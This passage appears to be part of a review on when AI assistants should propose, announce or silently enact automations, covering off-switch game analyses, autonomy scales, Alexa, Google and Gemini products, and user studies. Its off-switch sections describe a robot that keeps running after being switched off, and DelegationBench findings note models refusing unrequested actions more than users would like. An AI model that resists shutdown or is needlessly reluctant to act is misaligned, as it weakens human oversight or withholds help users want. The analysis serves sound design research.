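The result weakens when the person's answer is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car would be irresponsible to show the toddler a large red off switch. They then model an adult who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting over the robot's best alternative is:

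*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*

*R* is the average rate at which the probability that the person allows the action rises as *U* rises, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choice depends closely on how good the action is, and less when the robot has strong reason to favor its best guess and the person often overrules it.

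Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption of a normal distribution and allowed any rate of error. Their version needs only the chance that the action is good, the average gain or loss in each case, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. (Their main theorem prints the wrong probability in the term for losses, but the proof has the right one.)

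Suppose the user gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not they want the heating rule. Waiting then yields 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or 40.4 minutes, which is less than the 44 from acting. The assistant therefore does better to act on its own 90% confidence than to consult a user who is wrong one time in ten. If an unwanted run wastes 1,000 minutes instead of 10, consulting the same user is much better, because waiting yields 30.5 minutes and acting yields −55.

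Even for the costly rule, asking is better than doing nothing only if the user answers correctly more than about 69% of the time. If the user says yes to everything, every unwanted rule gets through and asking yields −55, the same as acting without asking. A confirmation button that users press without reading therefore delays the automation without protecting them from mistakes.

Rules are also harder to judge than single actions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the framework behind the off-switch game, points out that people make more mistakes as plans get longer and more conditional. To approve a heating rule, a person has to think of unusual evenings as well as ordinary ones. The essay suggests asking about small steps, which are easier to judge, but then the number of questions grows with the number of steps. A robot that asked before picking up each mug would be nearly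 useless. If questions count as a burden on the person, the best assistant will sometimes act without asking.

The essay also extends the game to many rounds, where a refusal becomes ambiguous. If a person switches the robot off because one action is bad, the robot may keep running because it calculates that some other action would be good. Adding a third answer, "drop this action but stay on", removes the problem. An assistant that proposes automations needs the same distinction, because a user who says "no" may be rejecting one rule or all further proposals.

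### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and only they know whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

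| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks and says nothing about the code, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, where the worst result is −1, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person can be better off if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

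The solution is simpler if the assistant can tell the person which code it has. The person can then agree in exactly the two cases where the code works, and the average is 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can share everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. The effects of partial communication are less predictable. In some versions of the game, the assistant's best strategy is to defer less often once it can send a limited message.

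With the client report, the assistant may have noticed that nobody has updated the spreadsheet, while the sender knows that the client is on holiday. If the assistant asks only whether to send reports every Friday, the sender has to decide without knowing about the spreadsheet.

### Whether the confidence is accurate

Even with a perfectly reliable user, an assistant can choose badly if its confidence is wrong. For example, Horvitz initially trained LookOut's text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one message in ten is relevant in a user's real inbox, a message with a score of 0.75 has a true probability of just 0.25, unless someone adjusts for the difference. LookOut would be about to act when it should do nothing. It kept learning from the user's own email, which could gradually correct the error.

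*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models are most overconfident on hard tests and are underconfident on easy ones, so a designer can't correct the models' confidence by subtracting a fixed amount. If the pattern also holds for predicting habits, an assistant would ask too often on ordinary evenings and too seldom on unusual ones.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes Gumbo, a desktop assistant that reads the screen, writes down statements about the user, and gives each a confidence. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. Gumbo's underlying model scored 0.17 on statements drawn from the email of 18 people. When five people used Gumbo on their own computers, it scored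 0.28, which was worse than the 0.25 an assistant would get by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. The statements were about people's work and interests, and it is harder to judge whether someone wants a standing rule.

The calculation is difficult partly because a single confidence score can combine several kinds of doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses prompts that make an agent rate its confidence and the ambiguity of the request separately. An assistant might be sure that it can send a report correctly but unsure whether the user wants it sent. Asking the user resolves doubt about what they want, but not doubt about whether the assistant can do the task correctly.

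A designer can also set the threshold from past examples. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its developers take example instructions with known correct actions and find the score that a correct action will exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action that scores higher. If exactly one action remains, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

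KnowNo doesn't need the model's scores to be true probabilities, but its guarantee may not hold if a user's habits change and new situations no longer resemble the examples. The guarantee also counts every failure equally, so an assistant could meet a 95% target even if most of its failures involved emails to clients. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when a weaker model should pass its work to a stronger one, found in simulations that a rule based on expected utility fails when the model's beliefs are badly calibrated.

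### Where the utilities come from

Someone also has to assign a value, such as 0.1 or −2, to an unwanted action. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Few people would find it easy to put a number on an unwanted appointment, let alone a lost client.

For each suggestion, Gumbo has a language model estimate the probability that it is useful, its benefit, the harm of an unneeded interruption and the harm of staying silent when the user would have wanted it. Gumbo then applies Horvitz's rule to these estimates. Too many suggestions still got through because the rule treats each one separately, and a tenth suggestion in the same minute is more annoying than the first. The developers therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute. A habit-learning assistant could have the same problem if it found 12 routines in its first month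 and each one passed the test for a proposal.

Language models also give uneven weight to the consequences of an action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in one respect. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect, although this is one of the main differences between the heating and the client report. The estimates for stakes and reversibility are rough, because about half of those pairs also differed in some other way.

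Whether the user had requested the action mattered most. Without a request, every model chose to act less often, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among three computer science students who judged the same scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Almost all the actions a habit-learning assistant considers are ones that nobody has just requested, so a model that relies on its own judgment may be more reluctant to act than its user would like.

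Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the work itself than when it judged a described action. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with tools to carry them out and a way to ask the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Several conditions changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show why. Still, it means a designer can't predict how often an assistant will ask by describing situations to it and seeing what it recommends.

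Models did much better with written rules. When a written policy listed what needed permission, the three models tested with it made the right choice at least 97% of the time. This is a reason to set rules in advance for a habit-learning assistant's high-stakes actions, such as never sending email to outsiders without approval, rather than have a model estimate the utilities each time.

The wording of a question matters too. Whenever a model asked a question, Pochampally replied with the same approval. The models went ahead after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing, which a plain yes doesn't answer. Similarly, if an assistant proposed lowering the heating "at 22:30 or when you go to bed", a yes wouldn't show which the user wanted.

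### Permission as a limit

Tang and colleagues have the assistant check permission before it compares utilities. It first discards every action that the user hasn't authorised, along with any that is too likely to cause severe harm. It then picks the best of the remaining options, which always include staying silent and can include asking for permission. If permission were just another utility, a large enough benefit could outweigh its absence, and the assistant could send a client report it calculated was valuable enough, even though the user had never allowed it to send email.

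In this scheme, the assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only a verified grant, change or withdrawal of permission can alter it. Accepting the assistant's suggestions doesn't change the record. A user who has approved 50 drafts of the client report has given the assistant good evidence that they like the drafts, but hasn't authorised it to send the next one.

Unlike the permission check, the check for severe harm still relies on the assistant's own estimates, so an overconfident assistant may let a dangerous action through. The off-switch game has a related weakness. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a reply by Carey, who showed that the game's assurances depend on the machine having correct assumptions about what the person might want. The institute would prefer a machine that obeys a shutdown command as long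 as one small, verified part of it works. A list of permitted actions is closer to that design than a calculation that depends on every estimate being right.

A strict permission check would also stop the assistant from lowering the heating as an unrequested trial, even when the calculation favours doing so. To allow such trials, the user would have to give standing permission in advance for a whole class of actions, such as any change to the heating that they can reverse from their phone.

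## Levels of autonomy and the defaults of current assistants

A user can give an assistant standing permission to make any heating change that the user can reverse from a phone, but the permission must also specify what the assistant tells the user, and when. Since the 1970s, engineers have described such arrangements with numbered scales of autonomy, which rank machines by how much they do without a person involved. The scales help people compare products, but a single number can leave out much of what matters when an assistant takes over a habit.

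### Ten levels for an undersea vehicle

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, and listed ten ways a designer could divide the work between a person and a computer. The original table ran to three pages, and most people know the shorter version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000. The version below is paraphrased, and its last column shows which levels match an assistant's five possible responses to a routine.

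| Level | What the computer does | Response to a routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Do nothing |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Propose |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | Announce and act unless stopped |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Act and report |
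| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Silent enactment |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Silent enactment |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Silent enactment |

Levels 2 to 4 match none of the five responses, because at those levels the person still has to set up the rule. An app is at level 4 if it points out that someone turns the heating down most nights but leaves them to open the scheduler.

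Three levels involve silent enactment, and some are riskier than others. At level 8, the new heating rule appears in a list that the user can open at any time. At level 9, the assistant chooses which rules to mention and may leave this one out as too minor. The harm an unwanted rule does depends largely on how soon the user finds it, so an assistant that starts rules silently is safer if it keeps a complete, readable list of them.

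The scale leaves out whether the person can undo the action. An assistant that turns down the heating and then reports it is at the same level, 7, as one that emails the client and then reports it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to undo, not on who approved it.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Critics have also objected that a single scale from manual to automatic implies that a person must lose control as a machine does more. A heating schedule is a counterexample, because a user who can read, edit and override it from a phone has both more automation and more control than someone with a manual dial.

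### Watching, deciding and acting

In the same 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A machine can have a different level of automation for each function.

This suits habit-learning assistants because they usually automate gathering and analysing far more than deciding and acting. An assistant that logs every tap does not ask before each entry, and nobody would want it to. It also looks for routines without asking. If it then proposes a rule and waits for an answer, only the decision is at level 5. Someone who hears that such an assistant "always asks first" may not realise how much it has already done. The agents that Nathani and colleagues tested have the same profile, since they have full read access but cannot act until the user accepts a plan.

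The four functions also describe more exactly the compromise for the client report, in which a rule drafts the email every week and a person sends it. The assistant can collect the figures, detect that a column hasn't changed since last Friday and write the text without asking, while the sender decides whether to send it. Parasuraman and colleagues favoured this kind of division where errors could have serious consequences. They accepted heavy automation of gathering and analysis but wanted people to keep more of the decision. They also asked designers to consider how each choice would affect the person's workload, skill and awareness of what the machine is doing.

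### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role that remains for the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision that is separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. To illustrate this, they take one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools, give it one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and describe five ways it could work:

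- **Operator (L1).** The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps when called on and may suggest actions, but it performs a suggested action only after the user approves.
- **Collaborator (L2).** The user and the agent share a plan and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
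- **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches an action that requires approval. The user can list those actions in advance.
- **Observer (L5).** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and shut it off, but cannot redirect it.

L3 and L4 agents differ partly in how they ask the user. In the example, an L3 agent asks what the user wants from the final report, while an L4 agent picks a casual format with bullet points and asks the user to confirm it.

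Proposing an automation is L1 behaviour. This is the bottom of this scale but halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's, so "a low level of autonomy" can mean different things. Announcing fits L4 loosely, because an L4 agent shows its plan without seeking comments, although Feng and colleagues do not describe a period for objections. Act and report also fits L4, unless the user has reserved the action for approval. Silent enactment is closest to L5, but the match is poor because an L5 user can only stop everything at once, whereas a user who discovers an unwanted heating rule can usually delete just that rule.

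Habit-learning assistants also fit these roles awkwardly because they can act without a request. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and their L4 user lists the actions that need approval and then submits the request. When an assistant finds a routine in a log, nobody has made a request, so the user has no natural moment to write that list. The designer has to ask for it on a set-up screen or choose one list for everybody.

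The same problem affects their proposal for measuring autonomy. An evaluator would run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement each round until the agent reached a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate would determine the agent's level. This measures how much help an agent needs to do a task properly. An assistant might format, address and send the client report perfectly every time, and so earn L5, even though the user never wanted it to send anything.

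Organisations have begun to use the roles to decide how closely to control their agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Such a scheme could control a habit-learning assistant too loosely, because the assistant behaves like an L1 agent while proposing a rule that may then run every week with nobody involved. Feng and colleagues raise a related concern about safety tests. They regard an L4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval as about as risky as an L5 agent that can do so alone.

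### Asking once or asking every time

Each automation therefore needs at least two levels, one for how the rule begins and one for how it runs. The heating rule and the client report give an example of each combination:

| | Asks before every run | Runs without asking |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks before creating the rule** | The user agrees to weekly drafts and approves each one before it goes out | The user agrees to lower heating on weekdays and hears no more about it |
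| **Creates the rule without asking** | Drafts of the report start to appear every Friday, and none goes out without a yes | The heating starts to go down at 22:30 |

An assistant that asks for approval only before adopting a rule and one that asks before each run are both at level 5, because both wait for the user's answer. For weekday heating, the first asks once and the second about 260 times a year. Only the second lets users make an exception on an evening when a guest is staying, provided they still read the questions.

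In adaptive automation, control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses "invocation authority" for the power to switch automation on. The person or the computer can hold this authority, or they can share it through suggestions and approvals. Earlier studies had shown that who holds it and which functions the machine automates separately affect performance, workload and awareness.

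The question of whether to ask also arises when an assistant revises a rule. Suppose a user approves a rule for 22:30 and then goes to bed earlier for a month, so the assistant moves the rule to 22:00. The user never agreed to the new time. An assistant that asks before creating a rule but revises it freely can end up, after several small changes, with an automation that the user would have refused. For the heating, the designer might let the assistant make small changes and report them. If the assistant wants to add a recipient to the client report, it should treat the change as a new rule.

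### Alexa Hunches

Amazon has moved its voice assistant, Alexa, along these scales in stages. Its Hunches feature, launched in 2018, at first only made suggestions. When a user said good night, Alexa might reply that the living-room light was still on and offer to turn it off. Accepting the offer turned off that light for the night but did not create a rule.

In September 2020 Amazon announced that Alexa would be able to act on hunches by itself. *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (Grossman, 2020) explained the change to device makers that December, and Amazon made the option more widely available to customers in January 2021. Customers who opted in could have Alexa turn off the lights when it had a hunch that everyone was out or asleep. Alexa could also set the thermostat to the temperature they preferred at those times, or put a water heater into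 energy-saving mode while the house was empty.

Alexa learns hunches from patterns of use, such as when people speak to it and when they operate their devices. It appears to use these patterns largely to infer whether anyone is at home or awake. Most households would want the action that follows, such as turning off a forgotten light. This is easier than learning that one person lowers the heating at 22:30, and it fails in a different way. If someone is reading quietly upstairs, Alexa may wrongly infer that the house is empty, although the assumption that nobody wants lights on in an empty house is correct.

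Grossman also describes how Amazon keeps two automations from conflicting over the same device. A thermostat may already follow a schedule, so Amazon gave manufacturers a way to hand control back and forth. When a customer lets Hunches run a Honeywell Home thermostat, the thermostat's own app turns off its schedule and location-based control. Customers who then try to create a schedule see a notice that doing so will disable Hunches. A customer who had set the heating to go down at 22:30 would therefore be replacing a rule they could read with an automated estimate of whether they are asleep.

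Alexa gives customers suggestions by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. They can opt out by saying "Disable Hunches" or by switching off the notifications in the Alexa app. Alexa acts automatically only after they complete a separate set-up, according to Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*. In the terms of the 2000 paper, Amazon starts customers with a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and lets them choose whether to extend it to acting.

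Completing the set-up turns on automatic actions and gives standing permission for whole classes of them. The customer can then choose among lights, plugs and switches, and groups of devices. These categories are based on hardware rather than the consequences of a mistake, so the customer has to remember whether a smart plug powers a bedside lamp or the pump in a fish tank.

The one exception to asking first is automatic grouping, which is on by default in the settings for groups and adds devices to groups according to how people typically group them. A group can determine what a command does. If Alexa adds a new heater to the bedroom group, an existing rule that switches off the bedroom at 23:00 could start switching off the heater too, even though nobody changed the rule.

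### What Amazon's percentages count

Two figures from Amazon seem to show people growing comfortable with an assistant that acts without being asked. Amazon reported in *Our Vision* (2021), a post for developers, that Alexa initiated one in four smart-home interactions "without customers saying anything". In 2023 Amazon put the share of smart-home actions that Alexa initiated at 40%.

Neither figure measures how people respond to silent enactment. The 2021 post attributes the result to features such as Hunches, Routines and Alexa Guard, a security feature that listens for sounds like breaking glass. An Alexa routine is a rule that customers write themselves or choose from a ready-made list. If someone writes a routine to turn on a lamp at sunset, the event counts as initiated by Alexa, even though the person made the decision.

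Rules also run far more often than people make decisions about them. Suppose a household gives Alexa three spoken commands every two days, or about 548 a year, and has set up one routine that turns off the lights at 23:00. The routine runs 365 times a year, so Alexa initiates 365 of 913 actions (40%), even though it has never acted on a hunch.

The figures also include mistakes, such as when Alexa turns off a light and someone immediately turns it back on. The 25% figure from 2021 and the 40% figure from 2023 can't be reliably compared, because Amazon counted interactions in the first and actions in the second, and defined neither term. One spoken command can produce several actions if it controls several lamps. To show whether people accept automatic hunches, Amazon would have to report how many customers who tried them still had them on months later, and how often people reversed Alexa's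 actions.

### Google Home and suggestions without habits

Google added "suggested automations" to its Google Home app in July 2026. In the release note, reprinted by Droid Life (2026), Google describes them as ready-made automations for purposes such as home security, morning routines and saving energy. They appear in the app's Automations tab. According to Google's instructions, to use one, the customer taps it, reviews it, changes the trigger, condition or action if they wish, and saves it. The customer can also dismiss a suggestion or rate it as good or bad.

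Creating a rule this way is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Once saved, the rule runs without further questions. A list in a tab doesn't interrupt anyone, but people who never open the tab won't see it.

Nothing in Google's description indicates that the suggestions depend on a particular household's habits. Kerns calls them prebuilt and notes that users could easily create the same automations by hand. A separate Google tool, Help me create, writes an automation from a typed or spoken description, and Google bases its suggestions on what the customer's devices can do. In 2023, Amazon similarly planned to offer lists of ready-made routines for its Ring cameras and alarms, based on which Ring devices a customer had.

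An assistant can make suggestions of this kind on the first day, before it has observed any routines. But owning a device is weak evidence of wanting a rule for it. For example, someone with a smart thermostat may like the house warm until midnight.

Google's editing screen would be useful for learned routines too, since it is often unclear from a log what should trigger the rule. The assistant could fill in its best guess and let the user change it while approving the rule. A yes-or-no question would not let the user make that change.

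### Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark, which Google introduced in May 2026, comes closer to the client report. It is an agent that works in the background on tasks across several apps. Google describes Gemini's tasks as proactive action "under your direction". Users can have Gemini draft replies, send emails and sort messages, and can set up schedules that start at a given time or when a condition is met. These schedules are full automations that Gemini runs without further prompting, but they begin with the user's instruction rather than a habit Gemini has detected.

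Accounts differ on how often Spark checks before acting. In a late May summary, Duke University (2026) reported that Spark needs explicit confirmation before it spends money or finalises an email to someone outside the organisation. That would put the client report at level 5 on every run. But Android Authority described a leaked onboarding screen with a warning that Spark could, in some situations, make purchases or share sensitive information with third parties without asking.

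Both accounts may be accurate. A company can design an agent to ask before high-stakes actions and still have to warn customers that it will sometimes fail to. Before the agent can ask, something has to recognise that the action is high-stakes, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for L4 agents. Ordinary software can easily detect an email to an outside address, but it is harder to detect that a document is being shared with a mailing list that includes the client.

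Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* is also more cautious than the Duke summary. It says that some tasks may require confirmation, and advises users not to schedule tasks that involve sensitive information or actions. It also warns that users who are offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Suppose the sender of the client report is on a flight on Friday afternoon. If Spark sends the report without asking, it goes out on time, but the sender can't stop it if the figures are wrong. Asking first would delay the report until the plane lands, but a late report is usually easier to explain to a client than a wrong one, which is a reason to have Spark wait.

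According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome requests permission the first time Spark needs to browse on a device. After that, Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. If preparing the client report requires looking something up on the client's website, a user who scheduled it weekly would still have to confirm it 52 times a year. The schedule would then mostly save the user from having to remember the report, because they would have to be there each time to let it proceed.

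### The developers' guidelines for their models

The company that builds a product chooses its settings, but the language model inside it also has its own tendencies. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September 2025 to cover agents that act over long periods. Under the revision, a model must work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. The scope can be implicit for familiar, low-risk tasks, but it generally needs to be explicit for high-stakes ones such as managing money. In either case, the model's actions should not surprise a reasonable user. The scope must also include a time or condition for ending the activity unless someone actively renews it.

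Few home automations meet the requirement for an end date. A heating rule that someone approves in October normally runs until they remember to delete it. Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant might ask the following October whether to continue. One question a year takes little of the user's time, and it would catch rules based on habits the user no longer has. Neither of the older scales provides for this check, since both describe how a machine gets permission and not how long the permission lasts.

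Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to suggest a different route to a user's goal, but not to do something other than what the user requested unless they explicitly ask for it. The constitution says that waiting for a person during long tasks can waste a lot of time, and it encourages Claude to find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or to make its choices visible and easy to reverse. It calls for special caution just before potentially destructive actions, since a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then.

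Silent enactment is hard to reconcile with either document, while proposing fits both. Act and report is less clear. It closely resembles Anthropic's advice to make choices visible and reversible, but that advice concerns decisions within an assigned task. An assistant that notices a user turning the heating down every night has no assigned task. If the user has given it standing permission to adjust the heating, it can reasonably set a new rule for 22:30 and report it, because the rule falls within that permission. Without that permission, the assistant would be adding a rule nobody requested.

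The documents describe what the developers intend, but models may behave differently. The models Pochampally tested gave almost no weight to whether other people would see the result of an action. A company that wants its assistant to treat the client report more cautiously than the heating should therefore write that rule into the product, as Google reportedly did for Spark's external emails.

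## Proposing an automation: benefit, interruption and timing

An assistant that has found a routine has to propose automating it unless it has standing permission, and the user has to read the proposal. Proposing automations is worthwhile if people adopt useful ones when an assistant suggests them and the suggestions don't disturb them too much. The closest field test took place in Virginia in the summer of 2014, with air conditioning instead of heating.

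### The ThermoCoach trial

ThermoCoach, a system from the universities of Virginia and Michigan, used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to learn when people were at home. After about six weeks, it emailed each household three new cooling schedules alongside the current one. The new schedules kept the household's usual temperature but added setbacks, periods when the air conditioning lets the house get warmer, mostly because nobody is likely to be home. The email projected a 5% energy saving for the gentlest schedule, "High Comfort", and said comfort would barely change. For "Super Energy Saver", it projected a 10% saving and warned that comfort would decrease. The household could start a schedule with one click or edit it first. If nobody clicked, the old schedule stayed in place.

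In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues describe a 12-week trial in which three groups of homes received a Nest learning thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, with the learning features off. Another let the Nest build a schedule from their adjustments and change the temperature when it detected no movement for a while. The ThermoCoach group programmed theirs by hand until August, when the researchers sent them one email of suggestions and asked for a response within 48 hours. This group saved 4.7% more energy than the hand-programmed group and 12.4% more than the group with automatic schedules.

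Pisharoty (2014), in *ThermoCoach*, a master's thesis on the same trial, compares both systems with programmable thermostats. ThermoCoach cut energy costs by 5%, and the Nest's own schedules raised them by 7%. The two accounts are consistent. If homes with programmable thermostats spent $100 on energy, those with ThermoCoach spent $95 and those on the Nest's schedules spent $107, a gap of 12% of the first group's spending. The later figure of 12.4% is probably the same gap, measured in energy instead of money. The thesis came out in September 2014, before the final interviews, so it may rest on fewer weeks of data. The number of homes also varies between sources. Pisharoty counts 39 and Mather (2015), in *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats*, counts 40, while Yang and colleagues interviewed 36.

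The 7% increase doesn't show that a Nest uses more energy than an ordinary thermostat, because the hand-programmed homes apparently had Nests too. Nest's website has advertised savings of 15% on cooling costs, according to Brandon, Clapp and colleagues in *Do Smart Technologies Deliver*. One summer of data from about a dozen homes in each group is too little to refute that claim.

The evidence that proposals change behaviour is stronger. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule. Of the 15 homes across the trial that started with a constant-temperature schedule, all six in the ThermoCoach group added setbacks after the email, and none of the nine in the other groups did. If six of the 15 were going to change anyway, and the email had been assigned at random, the chance that all six would be in the ThermoCoach group would be 1 in 5,005. The saving is also plausible. If the whole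 4.7% came from the eight homes that switched, and all the homes used similar amounts of energy, those eight saved an average of about 7.6%, which is within the range projected in the emails.

In interviews, people said the emails made them consider settings they would not have tried on their own. One man had grown up believing that keeping a constant temperature was most efficient. He picked the gentlest schedule because it let him experiment without fear of choosing something completely inappropriate. Another participant liked having several options because the choice made her household feel in charge.

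Most of the objections concerned things the sensors couldn't detect. ThermoCoach treated a home as empty when only the pets were in, and suggested 87°F (31°C) for a home with rabbits. One woman rejected warmer nights because she was having hot flashes. A family with a fish tank accepted a schedule but had to revise it when the fish began to look unhappy. Some people were too busy to respond, and one didn't remember getting the email.

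Even people who said yes did not always know what their thermostat was doing. One woman accepted a schedule with a setback of 83°F (28°C), saw that temperature on the thermostat several times, and turned it down each time without suspecting that the schedule had set it. In another home, the new schedule never started because of an error, and the household found out only at the final interview.

### Why the trial doesn't isolate asking

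Comparing ThermoCoach with hand programming is a fairly clean test of proposing a schedule against doing nothing, since both groups had the same thermostat and the same monthly energy reports. Comparing it with the Nest's automatic schedules does not isolate the effect of asking first, because the two systems also differed in what they sensed and how they made schedules. If someone always sets 75°F (24°C), a thermostat that learns from adjustments will largely keep to 75°F, while ThermoCoach would suggest a setback for the hours when the house is usually empty. ThermoCoach's schedule would probably save more energy even if both systems asked first, or if neither did.

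To isolate the effect of asking, the researchers would have had to start ThermoCoach's schedules without asking in some homes and propose the same schedules in others. Starting them without asking might well have saved more energy at first, because five of the 13 homes that received a proposal never adopted one, but it would also have exposed the rabbits to 87°F. The net effect after a few months would depend on how many people corrected their schedules and how many gave up on the system.

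Mark Newman, one of the researchers, argued from earlier work with Nest owners that asking has a further benefit. According to Mather, he thinks people who hand over all control also stop feeling responsible for checking that the thermostat saves energy. That may be true, but the trial did not separate this effect from the effect of the better schedules.

The participants were also unusually receptive. The researchers distributed more than 27,000 flyers and door hangers to find them, most wanted to save energy, and 25 of the 36 interviewed households reported a master's degree or a PhD. Each household in the ThermoCoach group received only one email of suggestions, so the trial can't show how people would have responded to repeated emails. A thermostat could ask about much more. In *Reef*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017) explored thermostats that recommend temperatures as well as schedules.

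### Waiting for the right moment

An email doesn't interrupt people until they open their inbox, but it is easy to forget. An on-screen message is harder to miss, but it interrupts whatever the person is doing. LookOut did this when it offered to make an appointment while someone was still reading the email that mentioned it.

To find out how long people wanted to read before getting help, Horvitz timed the gap between their opening a message and calling up the scheduling service by hand. The gap was a matter of seconds and followed an S-shaped curve, rising with the length of the message and then levelling off. LookOut used a standard version of this curve to decide how long to wait before offering help. Users could instead have it learn a personal curve from their own reading, or set a fixed delay. In a patent for the same idea, *Waiting prior to engaging in action for enhancement of automated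 service*, the wait has a minimum and a maximum.

LookOut also limited how long a question stayed on the screen. If nobody answered, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it stayed depended on the probability that the user wanted help, and it stayed longer if the user said something like "hmm".

A proposal for a standing rule can wait far longer than a few seconds, whereas an offer to schedule a meeting is of little use once the reader has moved on to other work. In the earlier heating example, delaying the proposal by a day loses the user only half a minute. The assistant can therefore wait until the user finishes a task or opens a list of suggestions.

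### Experiments with programmers

Programming is a convenient place to study timing, because software can record everything a person types. For *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for another 20 with one that also made suggestions unprompted. The suggestions appeared beside the code as one-line summaries, which students could expand, copy or ignore. Each student tried one of three versions:

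| Version | Wait between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with a preview of the change | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Suggestions only | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Frequent suggestions | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent version improved the students' work about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of the students wanted it, and they called it distracting and annoying. A developer who measured only finished work would have missed these complaints. Students with the frequent version also opened more suggestions per task than those with the slower version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences were not statistically significant. Frequent questions may also teach people to approve without reading.

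The frequent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the other versions' suggestions, so frequency may not be the only reason it was unpopular. The proactive assistants could read the student's code, while the ordinary chat assistant could not. Some of the gain in test cases must come from that access, and an assistant that could read the code but waited for questions might have achieved much of the same gain.

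Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, gave 18 computer science students three small Python projects, each with a different tool. One tool helped only on request. Another also sent messages and edited code unprompted. The last did the same, but showed a moving cursor and a short note about what it was doing, and sorted the conversation into threads. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated disruption at 1.6 for the tool that waited for requests, 4.6 for the unprompted tool without the cursor, and 3.8 for the one with it. With so few students, the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could be due to chance.

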